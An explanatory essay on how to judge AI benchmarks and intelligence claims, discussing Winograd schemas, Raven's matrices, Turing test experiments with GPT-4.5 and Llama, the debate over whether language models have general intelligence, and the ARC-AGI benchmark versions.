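The best score on WinoGrande rose from 79.1% to over 91% in about two years, compared with 94% for people. To find out whether such scores depended on the wording, Gevers and colleagues rephrased the sentences so that the blank came at the end. Every model they tried did worse. The largest Llama 2 model fell from 78% to 70%. Memorization can't fully explain the drops, because the largest Pythia model fell from 63% to 52% even though its training text contained none of the sentences.

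The researchers had to change the scoring along with the wording, so the drop may not show that the model fails on close variants. On the original sentences, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the words after the blank. The reworded sentences had no words after the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the two nouns instead. They suggest that the new scoring could account for the drop. The old scores may have been too high, but the experiment can't separate the effects of wording and scoring.

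### What the designers concluded

Davis and Leora Morgenstern helped create the challenge and co-wrote the 2022 review. They had believed that a program able to solve the schemas would have a reasonable amount of common sense, and they now say they were wrong. By the standard applied to the chess commentators, they changed their criterion after seeing the result. They also say so openly and give reasons, one of which applies to any test. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to use it too.

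The review by Kocijan and colleagues is less convincing in its claim that the high scores came with little progress in commonsense reasoning. They support this largely with failures elsewhere, such as transcription software that turns sensible speech into gibberish. Those failures show that AI systems in general lacked common sense, but not how these particular models answered questions about trophies. A model could have some common sense about sizes and containers and still lack it about much else.

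### What newer models do

Most of these findings concern models that are now several years old and shouldn't be taken to describe current ones. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, removed the faulty questions from a set of 200 Winograd sentences and gave the remaining 195 to models available in January 2025. The best model made three mistakes, but most models got the same question wrong. In that question, somebody stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink", and the models said that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. They may have used the old shortcut of associating pens with ink, but a model that gets nearly everything else right can't be relying on such associations throughout.

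The complaint that a method works only on one format also doesn't apply to general models. It was fair about IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011 but needed special engineering to work out what the show's oddly worded clues were asking. According to *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026), general models now do this without special engineering.

Doubts about what the schemas measure are more durable. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) found that language models that do well on Winograd schemas can do worse than older, purpose-built systems on pronouns in real texts. If so, a high score isn't a reliable measure of how well a model handles pronouns, let alone of its common sense.

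Trick-question tests of common sense support the same conclusion, though scores are rising fast. On SimpleBench, one early reasoning model scored 41.7%, and by November 2025 the leading model scored 76.4%. A group of only nine people scored 83.7%. *BrainBench* (2026) sorts its questions by the kind of trick, and the hardest kind involves an unstated physical constraint. In March 2026 the best model tested got 73% of those right, and stronger models have come out since.

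*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests whether a model relies on how likely an event is instead of on sentence structure. In "the dog the cat chased", the cat does the chasing, and a model that guesses from what dogs and cats usually do will get this wrong. On easy questions about fairly simple sentences, Claude scored 88.4% when the events were likely and 81.8% when they were unlikely, so it was probably relying partly on likelihood. Letting the model reason before answering helped most where guessing would mislead it. On easy questions about much more complex sentences, its score rose by 48.9 points for unlikely events and 13.7 for likely ones. The same model can evidently depend on a shortcut more in one mode than in another.

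### Raven's matrices and the wrong test-taker

A test can also work very well for people and still offer machines a shortcut. Raven's Progressive Matrices, which the psychologist John Raven published in the 1930s, are puzzles made of geometric figures. In a typical one, the test-taker picks the missing last figure in a three-by-three grid. Psychologists use the test to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. In 1990 Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell described two programs that solved puzzles from the advanced version. One did about as well as a typical university student, and the other about as well as the best students.

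There were two reasons not to credit the programs with a student's fluid intelligence. First, Carpenter and her colleagues had worked out that a handful of rules lie behind most of the puzzles, and they wrote these rules into the programs. For example, a feature may stay the same along a row or change by a fixed step, or the first two figures may add up to the third. People have to find the rules for themselves, which is a large part of why the test measures their fluid intelligence. Second, the researchers described the figures to the programs in symbols, so the programs never had to interpret a picture. The researchers wanted to explain how people solve the puzzles, and the programs didn't have to be intelligent to help with that.

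Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, calls the missing property external validity. Evidence that a test works on one group of test-takers doesn't show that it works on another. In Burden's example of the opposite error, a dog scores nothing on a written intelligence test because it can't read, though dogs clearly have some intelligence. A test validated on humans can therefore overstate or understate the abilities of other test-takers. Raven's matrices may still be informative about some machines, since the case against the 1990 programs wouldn't apply to a general model that solved new matrices without anyone supplying the rules.

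### Why the method matters

How a machine reaches its answers matters even when they are right, because two machines could behave identically and only one of them be intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block argued this in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagined programmers who list every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Their machine takes whatever the interrogator has typed, finds a conversation on the list that begins that way, and prints the next line. It would pass an hour-long Turing test, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

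Nobody could build Block's machine. With just ten sensible choices for each word, a 200-word conversation could go 10²⁰⁰ ways, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block knew this, and it didn't affect his argument about what intelligence is, but it does matter for judging real machines. No machine can get through a long, open conversation by looking up stored ones, but a list of answers to 273 published questions would fit on a sheet of paper. Block's worry is therefore most practical for a small, fixed, public test.

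Block's argument doesn't support dismissing a result as "only computation". He objected to one kind of processing and accepted that a machine with a richer kind could be intelligent, and both machines would be computing. A program that compared the sizes of the trophy and the suitcase, as Levesque had hoped, would be computing too. The phrase applies to every program, whether or not it uses the ability in question, so it can't identify a shortcut. "Only statistics" is sometimes more useful, because it can mean that the model relies on which words occur together. A critic who means that can name the words and predict which sentences the model will get wrong.

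Looking inside a machine to find its method has its own pitfalls. Researchers found they could estimate where places are from a language model's internal activity, and some took this to mean that the model had learned a map of the world. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, then recovered rough coordinates from a small, untrained network. Finding a pattern inside a network therefore doesn't prove that the network learned it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because their network received a blurred version of the coordinates while the language model received only names. Still, an untrained network is a sensible control for such claims.

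### Telling a demonstrated shortcut from an asserted one

Anyone who says that a machine took a shortcut should describe the shortcut precisely enough to predict the machine's mistakes. For example, if the machine picks the noun that usually goes with the last word, it will choose the pen over the coffee. No result could count against the claim that the machine "doesn't really understand", because that claim doesn't predict any particular mistake.

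The shortcut also has to be good enough to produce the score. Researchers can test this by giving a program only the cue, as Elazar and colleagues did when they deleted the nouns. If the score is far lower with the cue alone than with the full question, the machine is probably doing something else as well.

Even if a shortcut is enough to pass a test, the machine may not have used it. Altmeyer and colleagues play down AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solves difficult geometry problems, on the grounds that logic programs could already prove every theorem of Euclidean geometry. That is a good reason not to treat geometry as a sufficient test of general intelligence, but it doesn't show how AlphaGeometry finds its proofs. To learn whether a machine depends on a cue, researchers have to remove or reverse the cue, keep everything else the same (including the scoring), and see whether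 the score falls. They have to test the machine under discussion, because a 2026 model may not use a shortcut found in a 2019 one.

People should take the altered test too. If their scores fall as much as the machine's, the alteration may simply have made the questions harder.

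## Holding people and machines to the same standard, with the Turing test as the case

Giving people the altered questions guards against blaming a machine for a failure that people would share. Critics should apply the same check to their reasons for discounting a machine's success, such as that the machine sometimes makes things up, learned by imitation, or needed careful instructions. If a reason would also discount the success of a person who did equally well, the critic should either take credit away from the person too or drop the reason.

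The Turing test is a good place to practise holding people and machines to the same standard, because the same judge assesses both. Language models have now passed a version of the test, so people have had to decide how much a pass matters.

### What Turing proposed

*Passed the Turing Test* (2024) describes the familiar version of the game, which has three players. A machine and a person each converse at a distance with a judge, who is an average person, not an expert. The machine tries to pass as human, and the judge has to work out which is which.

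Turing reasoned that a judge who can't tell a machine from a person in conversation has no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. This avoids having to define intelligence, but it assumes that the conversation is the judge's only reason for thinking the person intelligent. We have other reasons for thinking that people are intelligent, and much of the later argument is about whether those reasons should count.

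In 1950 Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. People sometimes treat the remaining 30% as the pass mark, though he offered it as a prediction.

Gonçalves argues that Turing switched from chess to conversation because of his critics, and that he shaped other details of the game as concessions to them too. Jefferson, for instance, thought that sex hormones caused male and female behaviour, so he imagined that a real turtle would expose a mechanical one placed beside it. Gonçalves reads the versions of Turing's game that involve imitating a woman as a reply to this. If Gonçalves is right, the critics helped choose the task, which should make it harder for them to dismiss a pass. But Jefferson also demanded that a machine write from felt emotion. No conversation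 can establish that, so he could have kept his objection after a pass without contradicting himself.

### The test with two players and with three

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen began with a simpler game, in which each judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they found that GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games with its best instructions, while ELIZA passed in 22%. Human players passed in only 66%, so judges mistook real people for machines about a third of the time. It would be unfair to expect GPT-4 to convince every judge when people couldn't, but it still passed less often than they did.

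The three-player game is harder for the machine because the judge can compare it directly with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is human. In earlier tests of this kind, judges caught older language models more than 90% of the time.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports a three-player test whose results first appeared in March 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online workers. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chat windows side by side and had up to five minutes before saying which witness was human and why. The 1,023 games they analysed had a median length of only eight messages.

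The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. The last column comes from a later test in which every conversation lasted fifteen minutes.

| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both groups | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
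| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | Not tested |

A rate of 50% can mean that judges can't tell the machine from the person, but judges who aren't paying attention will also produce 50%. The experiment included ELIZA to rule this out. Judges picked the real person over ELIZA 77% of the time, so they could tell people from machines when the difference was large enough. ELIZA's 27% score with the online workers also suggests that 30% would be a poor pass mark, since a script from the 1960s nearly reached it.

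Another weakness of the statistical criterion is that it's easier to meet with fewer games, because Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its rate isn't significantly below 50%. Llama's 45% among undergraduates comes from 108 games, too few to rule out a true rate of about 40%. But GPT-4.5's rate was significantly above 50% in both groups, which neither guessing nor a small sample explains well.

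For the fifteen-minute test, the same researchers recruited 205 more online workers, who exchanged nearly three times as many messages per game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. Llama got 56%, down from 65% with online workers in the shorter test but still not significantly different from 50%. GPT-5 got 59%, and its difference from 50% was only marginally significant. These results support the finding that such models can pass, and show that the five-minute limit wasn't the reason they did. They can't confirm GPT-4.5's 73%, and they don't show how models would do against experts, against judges with money at stake, or over several hours.

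### Whether the persona was fair

The persona consisted of extra instructions telling the model to act like a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without the persona, the prompt still told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. It also included the instructions the human witnesses had seen, recent news, and details such as the participants' pay. With this prompt alone, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

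One could object that the researchers, not the model, worked out how to seem human. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a language model without any would fail trivially, for example by admitting that it is an AI. This is a good answer if the question is whether current systems can pass, but a weaker one if the question is whether they understand what makes people seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be worse at working out how to do so.

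Neither version of the experiment, with or without a persona for the model, matches people and machines completely. The human witnesses received no persona, which is one reason to compare them with the models that didn't have one either. But the people had an easier task, because they only had to be themselves while the machine had to pretend to be human. A better match for the machine would be a fifty-year-old whom the researchers had asked to pass as a nineteen-year-old student, and that person would probably benefit from advice about slang.

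The mismatch matters most for the claim that GPT-4.5 seemed more human than humans. Jones and Bergen chose the persona and the models after testing five prompts and seven language models, but they accepted whichever human witnesses signed up. They concede that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play the introverted nineteen-year-old.

Turing might not have accepted GPT-4.5's pass, since Gonçalves reads him as ruling out machines engineered specifically to pass. In a 1951 broadcast, Turing warned against arranging a machine's education so that it automatically grew into an intended form. He called this cheating, "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine". GPT-4.5 learned its English from ordinary text, which fits Turing's idea of a machine's education fairly well. But somebody wrote the persona for this test, and without it the model failed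 with the undergraduates. Gonçalves accepts that machines can now pass, but this pass seems doubtful under the condition he attributes to Turing.

### What the judges were looking for

The ELIZA results are evidence against the simplest form of a common reaction to a pass, that the test only ever measured gullibility. Gullible judges should have judged ELIZA to be human much more often. Those who did often had a reason. Some thought ELIZA was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, because it didn't fit their idea of a chatbot.

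The judges' questions are a better basis for criticism. In 61% of games they made small talk, and in half they asked about things like opinions, feelings and humour. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they mostly mentioned the style of the writing or the flow of the conversation. In some of the most accurate verdicts, judges decided a witness was human because it didn't know something they expected a machine to know.

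In 73% of the games against GPT-4.5, the judge picked it as the human and took the real person for the machine. Nobody would infer that these people were less intelligent than GPT-4.5, since the judges had hardly tested anyone's intelligence. For the same reason, GPT-4.5's wins are weak evidence that it is intelligent. Discounting the result on these grounds holds people and machines to the same standard.

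Jones and Bergen similarly conclude that the test measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. They had raised this concern in their 2023 paper, when GPT-4 had fallen short of the human players, so it wasn't an excuse they found afterwards. They wrote then that intelligence "narrowly conceived" isn't sufficient to pass and that the test has known limitations as a measure of intelligence.

A less convincing argument is that a machine can't win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the people it competes against. If judges decide mainly on style, a stylistic trick could be enough to beat most people, who aren't thinking about their style.

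### Which criticisms came before the pass

Scientific American says that GPT-4.5 passing the Turing test "barely made the news", and blames standards that rise with each success. That may be part of the explanation, but many researchers had lost interest in the test long before anything passed it. At a major AI conference in 1995, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford gave a talk called "The Turing Test Considered Harmful". According to Gonçalves, they objected that human conversation is a standard biased towards our own species. They also called the standard circular, because nobody had defined conversational competence except as the ability to pass the test.

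The complaint that the Turing test was never a benchmark is also old. Minsky and McCarthy saw Turing's proposal as a way to define the goal of AI and never planned to run it as an experiment. In 1995 Minsky urged Hugh Loebner, who funded the annual prize for chatbots, to "revoke his stupid prize". Minsky disliked the contest but admired Turing's article, which he had called "brilliant" in 1967.

As with chess, these dates clear only the people who spoke up at the time of moving the goalposts. Someone who first called the test worthless in 2025 can't claim Hayes and Ford's consistency, but can still use their arguments.

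Gonçalves defends Turing against six criticisms, and thinks they all stem largely from Weizenbaum. Turing had asked whether a machine could learn to imitate what people accepted as intelligence, while Weizenbaum asked how simple a program could be and still fool them. Critics then blamed Turing for encouraging trickery, which he had ruled out, and for ignoring how easily people see minds in machines, which he had described in 1948. Hayes and Ford complained that the 1950 paper contains several versions of the test and never settles on a proper design. Gonçalves replies that they mistook a thought experiment for a laboratory protocol, and that Turing varied the game to answer different objections.

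This is persuasive about what Turing meant, but it is harder to reconcile with Gonçalves's answer to the last criticism, which is that passing the test teaches us nothing about AI. He lists two discoveries, that models improve in characteristic ways once they have enough data and computing power, and that a machine can master language from patterns of use without anyone writing rules for it. Both are important, but researchers learned them by building language models and would know them even if nobody had ever run a Turing test.

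He also asks who, before a machine passed the test, would have claimed that using language requires no intelligence. That is a fair challenge to anyone who began to say so only afterwards, but not to people like Searle, who had held since 1980 that behaviour can't settle the matter.

### The argument from equal standards

Chen, Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a February 2026 Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that current language models already have general intelligence. Leon Bergen is not the Bergen of the Turing test study.

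They start from a common informal definition that a system has general intelligence if it can do nearly every cognitive task that people can. This requires breadth across areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and strong performance within each. A pocket calculator is superhuman in one area but has no breadth. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They want to judge machines' intelligence as we judge other people's, from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking at what happens inside.

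Erika Johnson, who summarised the comment for the university, describes its three tiers of evidence. The lowest is the Turing-test level of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues think that frontier models have reached the first two tiers, and that we can't require the third because hardly any human reaches it. Their argument has to depend mostly on the expert tier, because Jones and Bergen's judges rarely tested anyone's reasoning.

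In some of their answers to objections, they hold people and machines to exactly the same standard. Critics demand perfect reliability or mastery of every subject, but no person has either. Critics also object that models "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as fact, but people have false memories and assert them confidently. If these failings ruled out general intelligence, people wouldn't have it either.

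Other answers depend on imagined beings. Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that models have no body by saying that we would still call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio. They respond to the objection that models don't set their own goals with the example of the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. These examples may show that what we mean by intelligence doesn't include having a body or a will of one's own, but they don't show that people fail the same requirements. The comment also cites Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. But as Will Conner points out in the discussion at Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Hawking had a body and acted on his own goals all his life.

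The answer Chen and colleagues give about learning is their least satisfactory. Children learn from far less data than language models do. Chen and colleagues compare this with two chess masters, one of whom took ten years to reach a level that the other reached in one, and say that they are equally good at chess. That is true, but if general intelligence includes the ability to pick up something new from a few examples, the quick learner has more of it. The chess comparison doesn't show whether the definition of general intelligence should include that ability.

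### Replies about the definition

Daniel Story, also at Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet when critics include tasks that need a body, they call this "anthropocentric bias", an unfair preference for the human way of being intelligent. They could answer that they meant only cognitive tasks, but then they would need to explain which tasks are cognitive, and Feser (2026) objects in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that they never do. If "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence", the definition is circular.

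Feser's larger complaint is that the definition can't separate intelligence from a good imitation of it. He compares Chen and colleagues to a miner who defines gold as "a yellow metal" and then announces that he has found some. It is reasonable to ask for a better test, but miners tell gold from pyrite by looking for something the two do differently. Feser says that any improvement in a model's answers would only make the simulation more convincing, so no answer could ever count in the model's favour.

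Feser bases his case against machines on the claim that they respond to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meanings. The same argument seems to count against people, because a neuron also responds only to physical signals. Feser could avoid this by showing that human thought involves more than neurons, and he refers readers to a book for his account of intellect. Holding people and machines to the same standard doesn't refute him, but it shows that his case depends on a theory about people that many of his opponents reject.

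### Replies about the evidence

The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives probably the best reply, also at Daily Nous. He argues that treating a person and a machine differently when they behave the same way is not bias, because who produced the behaviour is itself evidence. In a grocery store, a quick look is enough to tell that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but it wouldn't be if you knew that many people had been making imitation fruit. Likewise, engineers have built machines to produce humanlike text, so humanlike text from a machine should convince us less.

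Maudlin is right that the same behaviour from a person and a machine needn't be equally good evidence of intelligence. He says we should credit others with intelligence when they do something "appropriately similar" to what we do, but he admits that we don't understand how we do it. A suspicious shopper can cut the fruit open, but we don't yet know what to look for inside a machine. Until we know more about brains, his standard gives us good reason to be cautious but no way to find out whether a machine meets it.

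Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, takes the suspicion too far. He says that engineers designed language models for "the explicit task" of deceiving people who judge minds by behaviour, so evaluating the models by behaviour is circular. But Jones and Bergen expected a model without instructions to admit to being an AI, which would be odd in a machine built to deceive. A weaker version of his argument is sound. Training on human writing makes a model's output resemble human writing, so resemblance alone is poor evidence of anything deeper.

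Test-takers with equal scores can have different abilities because they were trained differently, and law provides an example. In the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the philosopher and law professor Brian Leiter reports that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to their learning from written opinions, which often leave out considerations that the real decisions depend on. A model and a law graduate could therefore get the same mark on a written exam but differ in how well they would predict an appeal court's decisions. Marcus makes a more general criticism in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, where he accuses people who announce general intelligence of confusing high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

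Knowing how engineers trained a model isn't the same as knowing how it solves a problem, so our having built the models is a weak reason to say that people and models can't be compared at all. Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, calls the symmetry between them fictitious, and one argument for this is that we know the models' operating principles, whereas human intelligence is a natural phenomenon that we are still trying to explain. But Leon Bergen told Johnson that although the systems are highly capable, "we do not understand why we were successful" in building them.

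Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, examines an even stricter rule, which some scientists recommend because people tend to see minds where there are none. Under this rule, behaviour is not evidence of a mental ability unless some theoretical feature of the system supports the inference. The rule would have protected ELIZA's users from their mistake. But without an agreed list of such features, it would also stop anyone from learning much by testing a machine for dangerous abilities such as deception.

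### Matching the conditions

A fair comparison has to separate competence, which is what a system can do, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this distinction as basic to claims about machine cognition. A person who knows the answer may still fail because the instructions were unclear, and so may a model.

One contributor at Leiter Reports describes a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked language models to draw a possum and label its body parts. The drawings were good, but the labels pointed almost at random, with "ear" attached to a foot. The contributor concludes that the models lack experience of the world. Another contributor suspects that the makers trained the language and image parts separately and joined them imperfectly. A simple way to check would be to show each model a picture and ask in words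 which part is the ear, as we would with a person who couldn't draw.

The human participants and the model should also have comparable practice. If the participants get worked examples and feedback before they start, the model should be given the same examples. If the questions may have been in the model's training data, both should get new ones. If researchers report the best result from several prompts, they should either choose the prompt beforehand using separate questions, as Jones and Bergen did with their exploratory study, or compare that result with the best of several people's.

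Whether a model is below human level depends on which humans it is compared with. Another contributor at Leiter Reports quotes early scores of 2% to 14% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from experts in dozens of subjects, as a sign that models had a long way to go. Those scores are now out of date, and even at the time they couldn't show that models were below human level, because a single person would presumably get most of the questions wrong too. Critics can fairly compare a model with one person or with all the experts together, but they shouldn't switch to whichever comparison the model does worse on.

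The same discussion includes a proposal to match resources too, by comparing machines with humans who use the same energy and space. Otherwise, the argument goes, we are like people who fire a projectile from a huge cannon and announce that they have achieved flight. That comparison is right for a claim about efficiency but not for a claim about what a system can do, just as few people would say that someone understands less physics because their education was expensive.

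### When a different standard is justified

A stricter standard for machines is fair when someone can name a shortcut that was available to the machine but not to the person. Nobody has read most of the web, so a person who answers an old exam question correctly probably worked it out or studied the subject, while a model may be repeating an answer from its training data. If new questions have ruled out repetition and no other shortcut is apparent, the model deserves as much credit for that task as a person with the same score.

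It is also fair to infer less about untested tasks from a machine's success than from a person's. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Someone with an olympiad medal can almost certainly point to an animal's ear, but we can't assume that of a model with the same medal. This limits what the expert tier in the Nature comment can show, because a few brilliant results are weaker evidence of broad ability in machines than in people. Testers can address this by checking the other abilities directly, and if the model does well, critics would need a different reason to deny it credit.

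Finally, people may want more from a machine because of how they plan to use it. A company can reasonably require fewer mistakes from a model that will answer a million customers than from a single clerk. A model that doesn't meet this buying requirement could still be as intelligent as the clerk.

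## Judging the test that replaces a beaten one, with ARC-AGI as the case

When a machine passes a test, someone usually proposes a harder one. This may be reasonable, since scientists routinely replace worn-out instruments, or it may be a way to avoid ever admitting that machines have improved. The two look alike when the new test is announced, because in both cases a critic says the old test wasn't good enough and offers another that machines fail.

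The history of the new test helps to distinguish a justified replacement from a moved goalpost. Its designers should have a reason for it other than a machine having passed the old one, such as a flaw they had already described in print. The new test should measure the same construct under the same definition, or the designers should admit that they now want to measure something else. Before any machine passes, they should say what a pass and a failure would mean. They should also give the test to people, because a machine's failure on tasks that people also fail doesn't show a gap between them.

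A replacement that falls short on one of these points may still be a good test. But the fewer of them its designers can show it meets, the less a machine's failure on it should reduce the credit the machine got for beating the old test.

The ARC-AGI puzzles are a good case to practise on because they have gone through three versions since 2019, machines have scored highly on all three, and the organisers published many of their expectations along the way.

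### Intelligence as efficient learning

The ARC-AGI series began with François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it hasn't met before. By this definition, a chess master who took one year to reach a given level is more intelligent than one who took ten, provided both started with equally little knowledge. Chollet's formal version takes the difficulty of getting from what the system has seen to what it must do, divides it by prior knowledge plus experience, and averages the result over many tasks.

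Chollet argues that skill alone doesn't show intelligence, because developers can raise it with more training data or by writing their own knowledge into the program. On the AI effect, he therefore takes the unusual view that the critics McCorduck complained about were largely right. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used general intelligence to learn it, but a machine may have got its skill from its programmers. He concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task itself is to learn a broad range of new skills.

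This argument limits how he can later dismiss a success on his own test. He designed it to be the exception, so he would have to show that developers had prepared the machine for the test.

### Version 1 and the meaning of a pass

Each task in version 1 shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output. In one task, the input contains a diagonal line and a red obstacle, and in the output the line bounces off the obstacle. The test-taker must work out the rule from these pairs and apply it to a new input, filling in every cell of the output correctly. There are 1,000 tasks, each with its own rule. Solving them takes only what Chollet calls Core Knowledge, such as the idea of an object, counting to about ten, and symmetry.

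Chollet thought in 2019 that a machine that solved ARC's tasks as well as people could learn a wide range of other tasks from a handful of demonstrations, with a scope "close to that of human cognition". He called these claims "highly speculative" and compared them with Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to broad abilities. He also acknowledged that nobody had shown that scores predicted anything outside the test, and that the tasks might overlap enough to allow shortcuts. He found the format too rigid and would have preferred to let test-takers ask for new examples and get feedback, and to score them by how much feedback they needed.

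Language models did badly on ARC-AGI for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the nonprofit Chollet co-founded to run contests on the puzzles. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 cost limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute.

Whether that was human level depends on which people are used for comparison. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* gives an estimate of about 85% for the average person, based on some of the easier training tasks.

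Chollet called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough", but wrote that passing the test "does not equate to achieving AGI" and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. The result fell short of what he had hoped for in 2019, because nobody thought o3's scope was close to that of human cognition. But he seems to have lowered his expectations before the result came in, since he says the organisers had repeated the point about AGI "dozens of times this year".

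The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* notes that the puzzles began as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus and were only later called ARC-AGI. That change is an example of construct inflation. People who put "AGI" in a test's name and then explain that passing it isn't AGI can expect to be accused of moving the goalposts.

### Doubts about the high scores on version 1

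The Decoder's November 2025 article also describes labs' "relentless optimization machinery" as simply overpowering the benchmark. That description is unflattering but doesn't identify a shortcut. The ARC Prize Foundation, which organises the benchmark, tries to identify one in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version. It suspects that developers trained recent models on huge numbers of similar tasks, perhaps generated automatically. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned that code.

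This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data. It doesn't show that the model needed the data to solve new tasks, just as finding Winograd schemas in a training set doesn't show that a model recalled the answers. The organisers' suspicion does at least follow from Chollet's worry in 2019 that developers could generate new data at will for a benchmark's tasks, which he wrote a good benchmark should prevent. He believed his tasks met this requirement, but they evidently don't, since other researchers have written programs that produce new examples for hundreds of them.

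Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, looked for a different weakness by testing whether models that solve a version 1 task can also use its rule in other ways. They had five models write the rule as a program, sort valid examples from invalid ones, make up a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to an input. The models solved between 63% and 89% of the tasks in the ordinary way, but did all five other jobs successfully on only 21% to 58%.

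Much of that fall is arithmetic, because a model with an 85% chance of doing each job would do all five only 44% of the time if the chances were independent. Nobody gave the five jobs to a comparable group of people, so we don't know how far human scores would fall. Models often contradicted their own rule even after stating it correctly, which is more telling, because someone who had fully grasped the rule would seldom do that. Stronger models have come out since, and the experiment mostly used low reasoning settings, so it is weak evidence about the best current systems.

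### Version 2

Work on version 2 of ARC-AGI began in 2022, when the winner of the first big contest had solved only about 20% of the private tasks. It therefore did not begin as a reaction to o3's result, though it can look like one because ARC Prize released it three months after that result, in March 2025. There was also already a reason to replace version 1. According to ARC Prize, simply enumerating possible programs could solve up to half of it, and a method like that involves very little learning.

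The format stayed the same, but the new tasks require several steps of reasoning, with rules that apply in sequence and symbols whose meaning the test-taker has to infer. A typical task takes a person about five minutes instead of thirty seconds. Enumeration works less well on these tasks but still solves some. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network that searches for short rules. It solved 13.33% of the public version 2 tasks, using about thirty seconds of ordinary computing on each.

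More than 400 untrained people tried the tasks, and the organisers kept only those that at least two people had solved. This is much better human data than version 1 had. But only two to ten people attempted each task, so "100% solvable by humans" means that the group could solve every task between them. Any one member might score a good deal less.

Before the launch, Chollet predicted that o3 might score under 30% on version 2, while a smart person would score over 95%. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 differed from the preview and scored about 3%. The best entry in that year's contest reached 24%. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%.

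ARC Prize did move a goalpost, though people rarely mention it. Its 2024 grand prize was for an efficient, open-source system that scored 85% on version 1. Nobody won it, and in 2025 the organisers kept the 85% threshold but switched the contest to version 2. They announced the switch in advance, and the best contest entry on version 1 was still around 54%, so they weren't taking the prize away from a winner. Anyone who had spent the year working towards 85% on the old tasks could still fairly complain. The organisers paid out in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the private version 2 tasks and that three other teams passed 85%.

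### Version 3

Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to explore, work out what the controls do, guess what counts as winning and then carry out a plan. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Only 25 games are public. The organisers made the private games harder and deliberately different from the public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less.

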